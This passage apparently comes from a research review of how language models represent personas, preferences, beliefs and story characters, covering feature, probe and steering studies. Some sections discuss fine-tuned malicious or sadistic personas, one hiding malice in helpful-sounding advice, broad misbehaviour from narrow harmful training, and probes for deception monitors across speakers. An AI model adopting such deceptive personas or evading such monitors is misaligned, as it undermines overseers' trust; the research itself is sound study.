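Their dataset has three settings. In the Assistant setting, a user expresses one of 25 emotions, which is directed at the model, concerns the user or concerns somebody else. The researchers rewrote 100 everyday messages to fit each of these 75 combinations, which gave 7,500 samples. For the Roleplay setting, they put a sentence such as "You are Jane, an English teacher" before each of these messages. They did the same with three other personas, a CD shop janitor called Jamy, an assembly robot and a dog called Poppy, which gave 30,000 samples in total.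 In the Story setting, the user asks for a story that mentions one of 200 everyday concepts and has a character who expresses one of the 25 emotions, which gave another 5,000 samples. The model wrote 50 tokens in response to each of the 42,500 samples.

The researchers recorded features at two kinds of position. One was the boundary between turns, which in Gemma consists of five tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "model" and another line break. The other was pronouns, namely "you" in the user's message and "I" in the response. They then filtered the features in several steps:

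- They required a feature to be active in at least 40% of samples at a boundary token, or 60% for pronouns. The pronoun threshold is higher because a text can contain several chances for the feature to appear.
- They removed features that were about equally common in all six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and Story).
- They reworded the prompts and removed boundary features that depended on the exact phrasing.
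- They steered with each remaining feature on 12 prompts and generated 72 responses, in six groups of 12. A language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, had to find a consistent effect in at least 10 of the 12 responses in at least two groups.

Finally, they counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. To compare like with like, they left out features that were most active at "you", because the Story prompts do not address a character. The results were:

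| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features before filtering | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Features after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present in both Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Present in both Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Present in both Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The personas share far more of these features with the Assistant than with stories. They also become more distinct in deeper layers. The Assistant and all four personas share 24 features at layer 9 but only 9 at layer 22. Style features, such as "childlike" for Poppy, become common at layer 17, and subject-matter features peak at layer 22.

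Danilov and colleagues then steered the model with the features to see what they do. Fifteen made the model more like the Assistant, for example by having a persona offer help or describe itself as an AI. Six of these produce typical Assistant behaviour and were active on average in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of Roleplay samples. One makes the model validate the user's feelings and was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and every persona. The features for the Assistant's behaviour and identity were active in at most 2.2% of Story samples, except for one early feature.

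Two features at layer 9 were common in both Roleplay and Story but rare in the Assistant setting. Suppressing them made the model talk about a character instead of speaking as the character. Danilov and colleagues call the state that these features help to produce *Immersive Simulation Mode*. One of the two was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, 45% of Jane's and at least 97.5% of those for the other personas. Within the Assistant setting, it was most common when the user expressed stress or anger, and the model sometimes added stage directions to its answers.

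They conclude from this that a persona is a modified Assistant. It keeps a core of the Assistant's features and adds immersion and a character of its own. Story characters also have the immersion, but they lack the core Assistant features.

### Replying to somebody and writing a story

The difference between Roleplay and Story might come from the task instead of the speaker. In Roleplay, the model replies to an upset user. In Story, the user asks for a piece of writing and has no feelings for the model to validate. A feature for comforting the user should therefore be active for Jane and Poppy and inactive in a story, even if the model represents all its characters in the same way. The same applies to features for offering help or asking whether the user has questions. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that the Assistant has no occasion to express its traits while it writes a story.

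The Assistant and Roleplay prompts also share much of the user's text. When the emotion concerns the user or a third person, the prompts differ only in the sentence that assigns the persona. The boundary tokens come right after this text, so some overlap between the two settings is to be expected.

A feature's absence at the boundary is also weak evidence about a story's characters, because the next speaker after a story request is the narrator. A character may only speak several sentences later, or not within the 50 tokens at all. Of the positions studied, only "I" can belong to a character, and even that may be the narrator's.

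*As X, Do Y* (2026) suggests a way to separate speaker from task. It compares eight personas on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B-IT and measures how far each persona and each task shifts the activation. At the last token of the prompt, the shift from persona and task together had a cosine of 0.818 with the sum of their separate shifts. If the features in Danilov and colleagues' study add in the same way, researchers could estimate the effect of the task and remove it. They would need the same characters in both settings. For example, Poppy could comfort the user directly in one sample and comfort another character in a story in the next. Danilov and colleagues chose different characters for the two settings so that shared names and subjects would not inflate the overlap. As a result, no character's features can be compared across the settings.

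The filter for common features also affects the conclusion. It measures how evenly a feature is spread over the six categories:

H = −Σ p log p / log 6

Here p is each category's share of the feature's total frequency. A feature that is equally common everywhere has H = 1, and the filter removes anything above 0.95. A feature that is equally common for the Assistant and all four personas but absent from Story has H = log 5 / log 6 = 0.90, so it stays. Because the filter discarded evenly shared features at the start, the study could not find a core common to every speaker, which makes the near-total separation of Assistant and Story less surprising. However, a feature missing only from the Assistant has the same H as one missing only from Story, so the filter cannot explain why the personas share more with the Assistant than with Story.

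Danilov and colleagues used only four personas, each with a one-sentence prompt. They averaged over all their responses, whereas Lu and colleagues separated responses that fully adopted a role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. Some of the Assistant core may therefore come from responses in which the model only partly adopted the persona. The emotional messages may also have made the core look larger, since any speaker is likely to answer them with sympathy. Neutral questions would help show which Assistant features remain when the user doesn't need comforting.

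The language model judge is a smaller concern. In 191 responses from 25 features, it agreed with a human annotator on whether an effect was present 92% of the time, after weighting. The annotators saw the judge's description of the effect first, so this does not test whether they would have described it the same way.

Random directions are a better test of the steering results. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 at each of three layers, and 36, 30 and 20 of them passed the judge's test for a consistent effect, so the test is evidently not hard to pass. But none of the random directions made the model more like the Assistant, compared with 8 of the 108 real features at layer 9. The comparison is weaker evidence at layer 17, where only 5 of the 225 real features had this effect. At the same rate, we would expect fewer than one among 30 random directions.

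The main pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained. At layers 7, 15 and 23, the Assistant and Roleplay settings shared 45, 27 and 34 features, and the Assistant and Story settings shared 0, 2 and 4. The features for the Assistant's behaviour and identity were active in 74% of Assistant samples, 56% of Roleplay samples and at most 0.1% of Story samples.

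The model also had a feature for immersion. When this feature was suppressed, the model introduced an elven archivist called Lyra as "an expert in information management, classification, and retrieval". In long emotional conversations, the feature rose gradually over the first few turns, whereas Gemma's was active from the start. The replication makes it unlikely that the result is specific to Gemma or to one set of autoencoders. But it used the same personas and tasks, so the result could still be an effect of replying to a user.

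The safest conclusion is that a model replying as a persona still uses some of the features it uses when replying as the Assistant. It is still unclear whether a story character lacks those features because of who the character is.

### Emotions that any speaker can have

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their present-speaker emotion vectors were nearly the same whoever was speaking, so the vectors are not tied to the Assistant. At first, this seems to contradict the preceding finding.

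The two findings are compatible, because a model may use one direction for the anger of whoever is speaking and separate features for offering help or being an AI. Danilov and colleagues would probably have missed a shared direction for anger, because their filter would have removed it if it was equally common in all six categories. Features for emotions made up only 1% to 4% of the features that remained.

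A conflict would arise if the Assistant's anger and Poppy's anger had different vectors in the same model. The two studies used very different models, so neither shows whether they do.

If the core is real, the context-to-speech map could still use the same matrix W for personas and story characters, and anything that all personas share would go into the offset b. But story characters without the core would need a different b, so pooling the two groups would produce errors unrelated to how well the map preserves a character's traits.

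## Whether a probe trained on one speaker works on another

A researcher can train a probe on Ruth's lines and then apply it to Colin's without refitting it. If the probe still works, the model probably represents the property in much the same way for both speakers. The emotion vectors in Claude passed a version of this test, since the vector for the present speaker's anger was nearly the same whoever was speaking. Preferences and beliefs are a harder test because speakers disagree about them, so the probe has to give different readings for the same task or statement depending on whether Ruth or Colin is speaking.

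### Three possibilities

Suppose Ruth likes truing wheels and dislikes serving customers, and Colin has the opposite tastes. Let u(k, i) be how much speaker k likes job i, and let h(k, i) be the model's activation when it evaluates job i as speaker k. The model could represent these preferences in at least three ways.

With a *shared code and speaker-dependent values*, one direction d carries the preference of whoever is speaking:

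h(k, i) = u(k, i) · d + other information

With a *speaker shift*, the model rates each job once, in the same way for everybody, and adds a vector m(k) that marks the speaker:

h(k, i) = u(i) · d + m(k) + other information

Later layers would then have to combine the rating with the marker to produce Colin's choice. With *separate codes*, each speaker has a different direction:

h(k, i) = u(k, i) · d(k) + other information

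If Ruth's and Colin's directions are at right angles, a probe trained on Ruth detects nothing about Colin's tastes. The table shows the output her probe would give on his activations in each case, assuming the shared rating matches her tastes and the speaker shift adds 1.

| Job | Ruth's liking | Colin's liking | Speaker-dependent values | Speaker shift | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
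| Truing a wheel | 2 | −2 | −2 | 3 | about 0 |
| Counting stock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| Serving a customer | −2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | about 0 |

A speaker shift adds the same number to every reading, so the jobs stay in Ruth's order and correlations don't change. A study that reports only correlations therefore cannot detect it. If Ruth and Colin had similar tastes, speaker-dependent values and a speaker shift would both produce a high correlation, so speakers with opposed preferences make the best test. A model could also combine the three, for example by using a direction that is only partly shared and adding a shift.

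### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using speakers who were little more than names. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's.

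In the middle layers, the probes mostly still gave the correct answer, even though the model output Bob's wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%. In that test, the gap ran from 0.53 to 0.87 on average, so recovering 75% of it means an AUROC of about 0.79.

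This looks like a speaker shift, in which the model keeps one record of the truth for both names and something else in its activations makes it answer as Bob. But the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and Bob had no history or personality and made only one kind of mistake in each model. Fine-tuning may just have taught the models to change the answer in their last layers. A model may be more likely to represent a character's views when the character has a description.

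### From choices to a preference probe

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied personas with much more distinct tastes. They showed a model two tasks at a time and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices, they fitted a score μ, called a utility, for each task:

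P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a task that scores one point higher than another should win 84% of the time.

They then presented each task alone and stored one activation, taken at the token that ends the user's turn for Gemma 3 27B and at the last token before the reply for Qwen 3.5 122B. They fitted a ridge regression to 4,000 tasks, chose the penalty on another 1,000 and tested the probe on the remaining 1,000, using utilities from a separate round of choices.

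| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with utilities, held-out topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Gap between true and false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Change in probability of choosing a task, from steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A probe could score well by detecting mathematics, if the model usually prefers mathematics. The results on held-out topics make this less likely, and a probe fitted to a separate text encoder did worse on both models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, gives correlations on held-out topics of 0.35 for a weaker encoder and 0.82 for Gemma.

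### From the Assistant to an evil persona

To choose personas with different tastes, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of 15 candidates on Gemma and grouped similar ones. They chose a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that describes itself as conscious, and a character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. They put each persona's description just before the task in the user's message. They had trained the main probe only on the Assistant, without any description.

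This probe's correlation with the evil persona's utilities was +0.243. If the probe read the Assistant's preferences whoever was speaking, as a speaker shift predicts, that figure should have been about −0.146, the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the evil persona's. Gilg and colleagues repeated the test with a probe from each of the seven speakers, and in all 42 pairings the probe did better than the similarity between the two speakers' utilities would predict.

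These results rule out both a pure speaker shift and completely separate codes, but the code is far from fully shared. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. When both speakers were personas other than the Assistant, the probe's readings correlated at 0.43 on average with the utilities of the persona in the prompt and at 0.674 with those of the persona it was trained on. In the bicycle shop example, Ruth's probe would give Colin's activations a ranking more like Ruth's than Colin's.

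The probes' directions had an average cosine of only 0.09. Gilg and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that the codes are separate, because different weights can give similar predictions when the entries of an activation are correlated. Training on more personas is more informative. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on other personas rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A probe trained on one persona can use features that happen to correlate with that persona's tastes, and adding personas makes those features less useful. The improvement suggests that there is a shared component and that a probe trained on one persona finds it imperfectly.

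The positive result for the evil persona needs replication. In the earlier report, on the same Gemma model, a probe trained on the default Assistant had a correlation of −0.16 for a sadist who was also called Damien Kross. A probe trained on another villain reached 0.68 for him. The two reports used different samples of tasks and read different but neighbouring tokens and layers. These differences may explain the change in sign, but if they do, the result is fragile.

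In a second experiment, Gilg and colleagues used matched pairs instead of correlations across thousands of tasks. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant reply to each and read the probe at the end of the reply. When Gemma was the Assistant, the readings were 4.52 points lower on average for the harmful versions than for the harmless ones. With the evil persona's description in the prompt, they were 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. A speaker shift that adds the same amount to every reading would leave the gap unchanged, so it cannot explain the reversal in Gemma. But when they read the probe at the end of the request, Gemma's gap narrowed without reversing, and Qwen's did the same at both positions.

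### Steering the choices

The researchers also tested whether the direction affects choices. They added it to the activations over one task's tokens and subtracted it over the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, increasing the strength from −6% to +6% of the average activation's length raised the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to 0.99. They chose this range after seeing the results, but random directions of the same length had no effect.

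The same direction worked under all six personas, with an average change from 0.05 to 0.95. Steering with it could make the evil persona choose the harmless task, which is evidence that the direction does more than increase obedience to the persona's description. In the earlier report, the shift was only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was already undecided. That report used a probe from layer 31, while the later study found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, so the earlier direction may have come from too late in the network.

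When Gilg and colleagues instead deleted the direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Strangely, deleting random directions changed more choices. The model evidently has other ways to choose, so the shared direction can control preferences without being the main one the model normally uses.

On Qwen, steering at the best layer produced a change of only 0.06, even though the probe there predicted utilities better than Gemma's. The test used just ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger steering did not help. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parameters, which Gilg and colleagues suggest may make single-layer steering less effective. There is good evidence that a shared direction influences choices in Gemma, but none for Qwen.

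### Characters in the weights

When a prompt describes a persona, a probe might respond to the words of the description. Fine-tuning a model to play the character avoids this. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned into characters, such as a sarcastic one and a poetic one. For all eleven, the probe's predictions matched the character's utilities more closely than the original model's utilities did. This included a character who hides malice in helpful-sounding advice and whose preferences ran slightly against the original model's. The researchers picked the best of five layers for each character, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

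They then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B into a sadist, and neither probe transferred to the other character. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Within their own contexts, the two probes reached 0.94 and 0.71. This is the study's best evidence for separate codes. It could mean that fine-tuning gives a character a separate code, that large models represent characters more separately, or that this particular training disrupted the old direction. Testing the six prompted personas on Qwen would help separate the effect of the model from that of fine-tuning.

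### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

A preference belongs to the person who has it, but a fact is the same for everyone. When a model plays Charles Darwin in 1882, it could represent the existence of the aether as true because Darwin would have believed in it, or as false because the model has read modern physics. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They wrote 120 statements of each kind for every persona. For Darwin, Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples:

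| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, because only the persona's opinion separates them. Sturgeon and colleagues induced each persona in four ways:

- A system prompt described the person's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
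- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person without naming the person.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers that another model had written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character and then to describe itself as that character.

Llama 3.3 70B identified as the persona every time with the system prompt, 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning, and 50.4% of the time with 32 biographical facts.

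They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements without any persona. They then read it at the last token of each historical statement, which they placed in the user's turn. Placing it in the model's turn did not change the results much. At layer 30, the average change in the probe's raw score was:

| Kind of statement | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts true in every era | −2.38 | −2.55 |
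| True, and the persona would accept it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, and the persona would reject it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, but the persona would accept it | −0.91 | −0.07 |

All the scores fell, including those for undisputed facts. This resembles a shift caused by the change of speaker, although the longer prompt may have caused some of it. A detector with a fixed threshold would label many true statements false. Scores for the persona's mistaken beliefs fell less than scores for other falsehoods, so the scores also depend partly on what the persona believes.

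That part is small on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the persona's mistaken beliefs by 0.05, and Open Character Training raised them by 0.12. Much of the effect may also not be specific to the individual. With biographical facts about Darwin in the prompt, the difference between the two kinds of false statement was 0.88 in raw units. It was 0.67 with facts about the other personas and about 0.33 with ordinary encyclopedia facts. Facts about Darwin therefore added only 0.21 over facts about the other personas.

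Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods that a persona would accept from those it would reject. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). The model could therefore represent what people in an era believed separately from what is true, and use the first representation when it speaks as Darwin. But a superseded theory also reads differently from an invented mistake, so a classifier given only the text might separate them too. The near-zero cosine shows that this probe differs from the truth probe, but it doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction when it speaks as Darwin.

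### Under challenge

To see how firmly the personas held their beliefs, the researchers put a mistaken claim in the model's mouth and challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Llama's results were:

| | Fine-tuning | Open Character Training |
|---|---|---|
| Defended a falsehood the persona would accept | 14.2% | 62.3% |
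| Defended a falsehood the persona would reject | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| Reasoned from a falsehood the persona would accept | 34.5% | 70.1% |

The fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether, replying that he was no physicist. His description calls him modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the reply could be good acting and not a sign that the model represents the claim as false. But the fine-tuned personas defended true statements from their era 64.9% of the time, so modesty is not the whole explanation. When challenged, they were also more likely to defend statements with higher truth readings, although the correlation was only 0.21.

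Open Character Training also changed the truth direction. A truth probe retrained on the resulting models had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original probe, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. This could be a step towards separate codes, as with the sadist on Qwen. However, the original probe still gave higher readings for the persona's mistaken beliefs, so the two codes were not completely separate.

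For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on harmful advice in a narrow field, which can make a model misbehave much more broadly. In these models, statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the scale from false to true, more than any persona's beliefs did. How much a model's representation of truth shifts seems to depend on the kind of training as well as on how convincingly the model plays a persona.

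### Facts that reverse during a conversation

So far, the truth readings have moved only a little. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression trained on general questions gave each answer a factuality score φ. They then added up the differences between the correct and incorrect answers:

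margin = Σ [φ(correct answer) − φ(incorrect answer)]

A positive margin means that the correct answers score higher. A constant shift would again cancel out.

They first told the model it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly. The margin became negative, so their first direction may have represented the expected answer rather than the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and kept a direction that was right in both settings.

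Next, they replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it praises the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 95.0% on general questions and from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras.

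The direction had not reversed, since it still ranked the answers to general questions correctly, but the answers about chakras had moved along it. This favours a shared code with speaker-dependent values, at least for the subjects the speaker has talked about. The opposite-day training does not guarantee that the direction represents truth, because it accounts for only one instruction to answer wrongly. The direction could still represent whatever the current speaker is committed to saying.

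Lampinen and colleagues replayed the scripts as a control and also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The results were similar. The change can happen even when the model did not choose the words, so researchers can study it with existing dialogue.

In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin went back and forth as Gemma took each side. This is the closest of these experiments to Ruth and Colin, because two speakers share one context and disagree. However, each side's latest arguments came just before the questions, so the readings may have followed the most recent text instead of the speaker. Science-fiction stories moved the margin much less than conversations did, which suggests that fictional content alone is not enough. But one of the two stories was about a civilisation inside the Sun, and neither repeated the claims from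 the conversations. A better control would put the same chakra script inside a story.

Even when a probe still reads correctly for a new speaker or conversation, steering with its direction may not have the same effect, because later layers can use the direction differently. At the token before the answer, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model answer "Yes" more often in an empty context. After the chakra conversation, the same direction had the opposite effect, while after the consciousness conversation it worked as before. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction, by contrast, pushed every persona's choices the same way.

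### Why the truth results differ

Truth-probe readings barely changed for Darwin's belief in the aether but reversed for the chakra enthusiast's claims. The two studies used different models and probes, which may explain part of the difference. It probably also matters that the chakra enthusiast had made such claims for several turns, while the other prompt only described Darwin. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), instructions to assess truth changed which tasks a truth probe transferred to, so prompt wording can also matter.

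Model size may also contribute. The reversal was weaker in Gemma's 12B version than in the 27B version, and the 4B version showed little change. But size alone cannot explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B is larger than all three and its truth readings moved only slightly.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single code for everything about a speaker. When a prompt sets the speaker, preferences fit a partly shared code whose values depend on the speaker. Long role-play can make the values for factual claims depend on the speaker too. A short description of a historical figure mostly shifts the activations. The best evidence for separate codes comes from a single fine-tuned model.

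Building a deception monitor that works across speakers requires finding the part of the representation they share. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used the method behind the Assistant Axis. They computed the average activations of eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant in Llama 3.2 3B, and kept the three leading principal components. Probes trained on activations projected onto these components transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes trained on whole activations, although some did worse on new examples from their own dataset. The test varied the dataset but not the speaker, so it does not show that the components would work for an unfamiliar character.

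To test the disagreement over truth directly, a researcher could have Darwin argue for the aether over ten turns while a second speaker in the same script argues against it. After each turn, the researcher would ask both speakers the same questions and apply the same truth probe to the activations at their answers. If the readings diverged only as the argument went on, the positions the speakers had taken would affect the readings more than how the speakers were described.

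## How models keep track of the people in a story

To answer as Darwin or as Colin, a model has to retrieve the facts the text gives about him and keep them separate from the facts about everyone else. To find out how the model retrieves these facts, researchers mostly replace some of its activations with activations from another text and see how the answer changes.

### Beakers, chests and keys

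Early work was more about objects than people. If Ruth takes the only object out of a drawer, the drawer is now empty, even if this is never stated. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested whether activations follow such unstated changes. Li, Nye and Andreas fine-tuned the models BART and T5 on instructions for pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid and on transcripts of text adventure games.

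A classifier labelled statements such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or unknown, using two vectors. The first was the average of the model's encoder activations when it was run on the statement. The second was the average of the activations over the words in the story that mention the chest. The table shows how often the classifier got every fact about an object right.

| | Beakers | Games |
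|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Model with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7% | 74.1% |

The probes beat both baselines, but on the beaker scenes they were only about 13 points ahead of the baseline that assumes nothing changes. Even the better of the two probes, T5's, labelled every fact correctly in only 14.3% of beaker scenes and 53.8% of game scenes.

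In the beaker task, the probe read each beaker's final contents from the activations over the opening sentence, which described its initial contents. This was possible only because BART and T5 have encoders in which early words can attend to later ones. Most current chat models process text from left to right, so the activations over Colin's introduction stay the same whatever happens to him afterwards. If Ruth promotes him in the third scene, the model has to store the promotion at a later token, and a context vector taken from the opening note will not contain it.

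Li and colleagues also edited the representations and reported predictable effects on the text the models generated. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), however, evaluated language models by their predictions instead of by probes, and concluded that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it.

### Swapping two people's homes

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied how a model keeps track of which facts belong to which person. The short passages in its main task all followed one form. With our characters, a passage would read, "Ruth lives in the capital city of France. Colin lives in the capital city of Thailand." When asked which city Colin lives in, the model should answer Bangkok. It cannot have learned during training where Colin lives, so the link between him and Thailand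 must be in the activations.

They proposed that the model gives each pair a mark, which they call a *binding ID*, and adds it to the activations of both members:

activation at the person = f(person) + p(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + q(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Colin, the model looks up the country whose mark has the same k as Colin's mark.

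If this is right, exchanging the marks should exchange the homes. The intervention has three steps:

1. Run the model on many passages and average the activation at the second country minus the activation at the first. The countries themselves vary at random and cancel out, which leaves d = q(1) − q(0).
2. In Ruth and Colin's passage, add d at "France" and subtract it at "Thailand". France now has the second mark and Thailand the first.
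3. Ask the questions. The model should now place Colin in Paris and Ruth in Bangkok.

The researchers changed the activations at every layer and held the rest of the passage fixed. They could also swap the people's marks, using a difference vector computed from people. Swapping both the people's and the countries' marks should restore the original answers, since each person would again match their own country. The table shows LLaMA 30B's accuracy, counting the original countries as correct.

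| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' marks | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's marks | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Use random vectors for both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The fourth row is the most convincing, because if a single exchange had lowered accuracy by damaging the activations, a second exchange would have been unlikely to repair them.

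Feng and Steinhardt also changed the information the model uses to tell where each token is, in effect moving the two people past each other in the passage. The answers barely changed, so the mark must be stored in the vector itself rather than come only from the vector's place in the text. When they moved the countries instead, the model became slightly more likely to answer with later countries, regardless of who lived there. They treat this as a separate bias.

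Binding IDs appeared in every sufficiently large model tested from two families, Pythia and LLaMA, and IDs from one task also worked in others. But the models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task. The tests also showed that a model confuses two people more easily when their binding IDs are close together, which could become a problem in a story with a large cast.

### How much of a name is in one activation

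A binding ID marks which person a fact belongs to, but the model also has to produce the person's name. Names often take several tokens, and most studies read only the last token's activation. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of the name that activation contains. They gave the activation to the same model without the surrounding text and tried to make it write the full name. To prompt it, they trained one extra input vector for each layer and left the model's weights unchanged.

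The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and middle layers gave the best results. In a control test with random three-token sequences, Phi-2, one of those models, reproduced only 9%. The researchers conclude that models have a specific way of representing named entities. However, success depended more on how common a name was in training data than on how many tokens it had. Some of this success may come from the model completing a familiar name from its last fragment, such as "Eiffel Tower" from "-fel Tower". The names came from a standard dataset of named entities, so models might do worse on a novelist's invented surnames.

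When the researchers restored the surrounding text, Phi-2's score rose from 64% to 93%. The model apparently leaves part of the name where it first appeared and retrieves it when needed.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how models do this kind of retrieval when they read short stories about two characters. A story about Ruth and Colin would read: "Colin grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Ruth grabs another opaque cup and fills it with coffee." The question for the model is what Ruth believes the cup contains.

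Their explanation starts from *ordering IDs*, which record whether something is the first or second of its kind. Colin is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the model then finds the answer as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the characters and objects contain their ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" contains copies of the IDs for Ruth and the cup, together with its own ID, "second drink".
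3. By layer 34, the model has passed the IDs for the Ruth and the cup in the question to the last token before the answer. Attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token's activation contains "second drink" but not yet the word "coffee".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this ID to find "coffee" and copies the word itself.

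The researchers call steps 3 and 5 *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model places two copies of the same information at different tokens and later uses one to find the other. An attention head computes its weight on an earlier position t′ from two vectors:

A(t, t′) ∝ exp(q(t)·k(t′) / √d)

Here q(t) is a linear function of the activation at the current position, k(t′) is a linear function of the activation at the earlier position, and d is the number of entries in each. If both activations contain the ID for Ruth, q·k can be large, and the head copies whatever else the earlier activation contains. This would fit the emotion readings in Claude that rose again when the text mentioned someone a second time with a pronoun.

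To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues used a second story that reversed the order and changed the drinks. In our version, Ruth fills the cup with tea, and then Colin fills the bottle with water. The question stays the same, so the answer is tea. Copying the last token's activation from the second story into the first after layer 56 changed the model's answer from coffee to tea in all 80 cases, as expected if the activation contains the word.

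When they copied the activation from layers 34 to 52 instead, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This is hard to explain unless the activation contained something like "first drink", which refers to tea in the second story but to beer in the first.

Another test supports the idea of two copies. The researchers swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and objects, and the answer changed only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies changed together and still matched.

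They report the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. But they chose the three models for their good performance and used only stories whose questions the models answered correctly, so the results describe how a model gets these questions right. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave the right answer only 52.7% of the time even when neither character could see the other, and a model that fails may be doing something else.

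### A character's belief and the true state

Suppose Colin puts a pump in a drawer and goes out, and Ruth then moves it to a shelf. Colin still believes the pump is in the drawer. Psychologists use stories like this to test *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what other people think or know. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied probes to this distinction between belief and reality. For this story, a probe for Colin's belief should give "drawer" and a probe for the true state should give "shelf". According to Prakash and colleagues, simple linear probes could recover the beliefs of different agents, and changing the model's representations of those beliefs substantially changed its performance on theory-of-mind tests.

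This may not be theory of mind. A story has to reveal whether Colin saw the pump move, so a probe could label his belief correctly by detecting phrases like "while he was out", even if the model represented nothing about his point of view. A good control would use stories with the same phrase in which Ruth moves something else, so that Colin's belief about the pump stays true.

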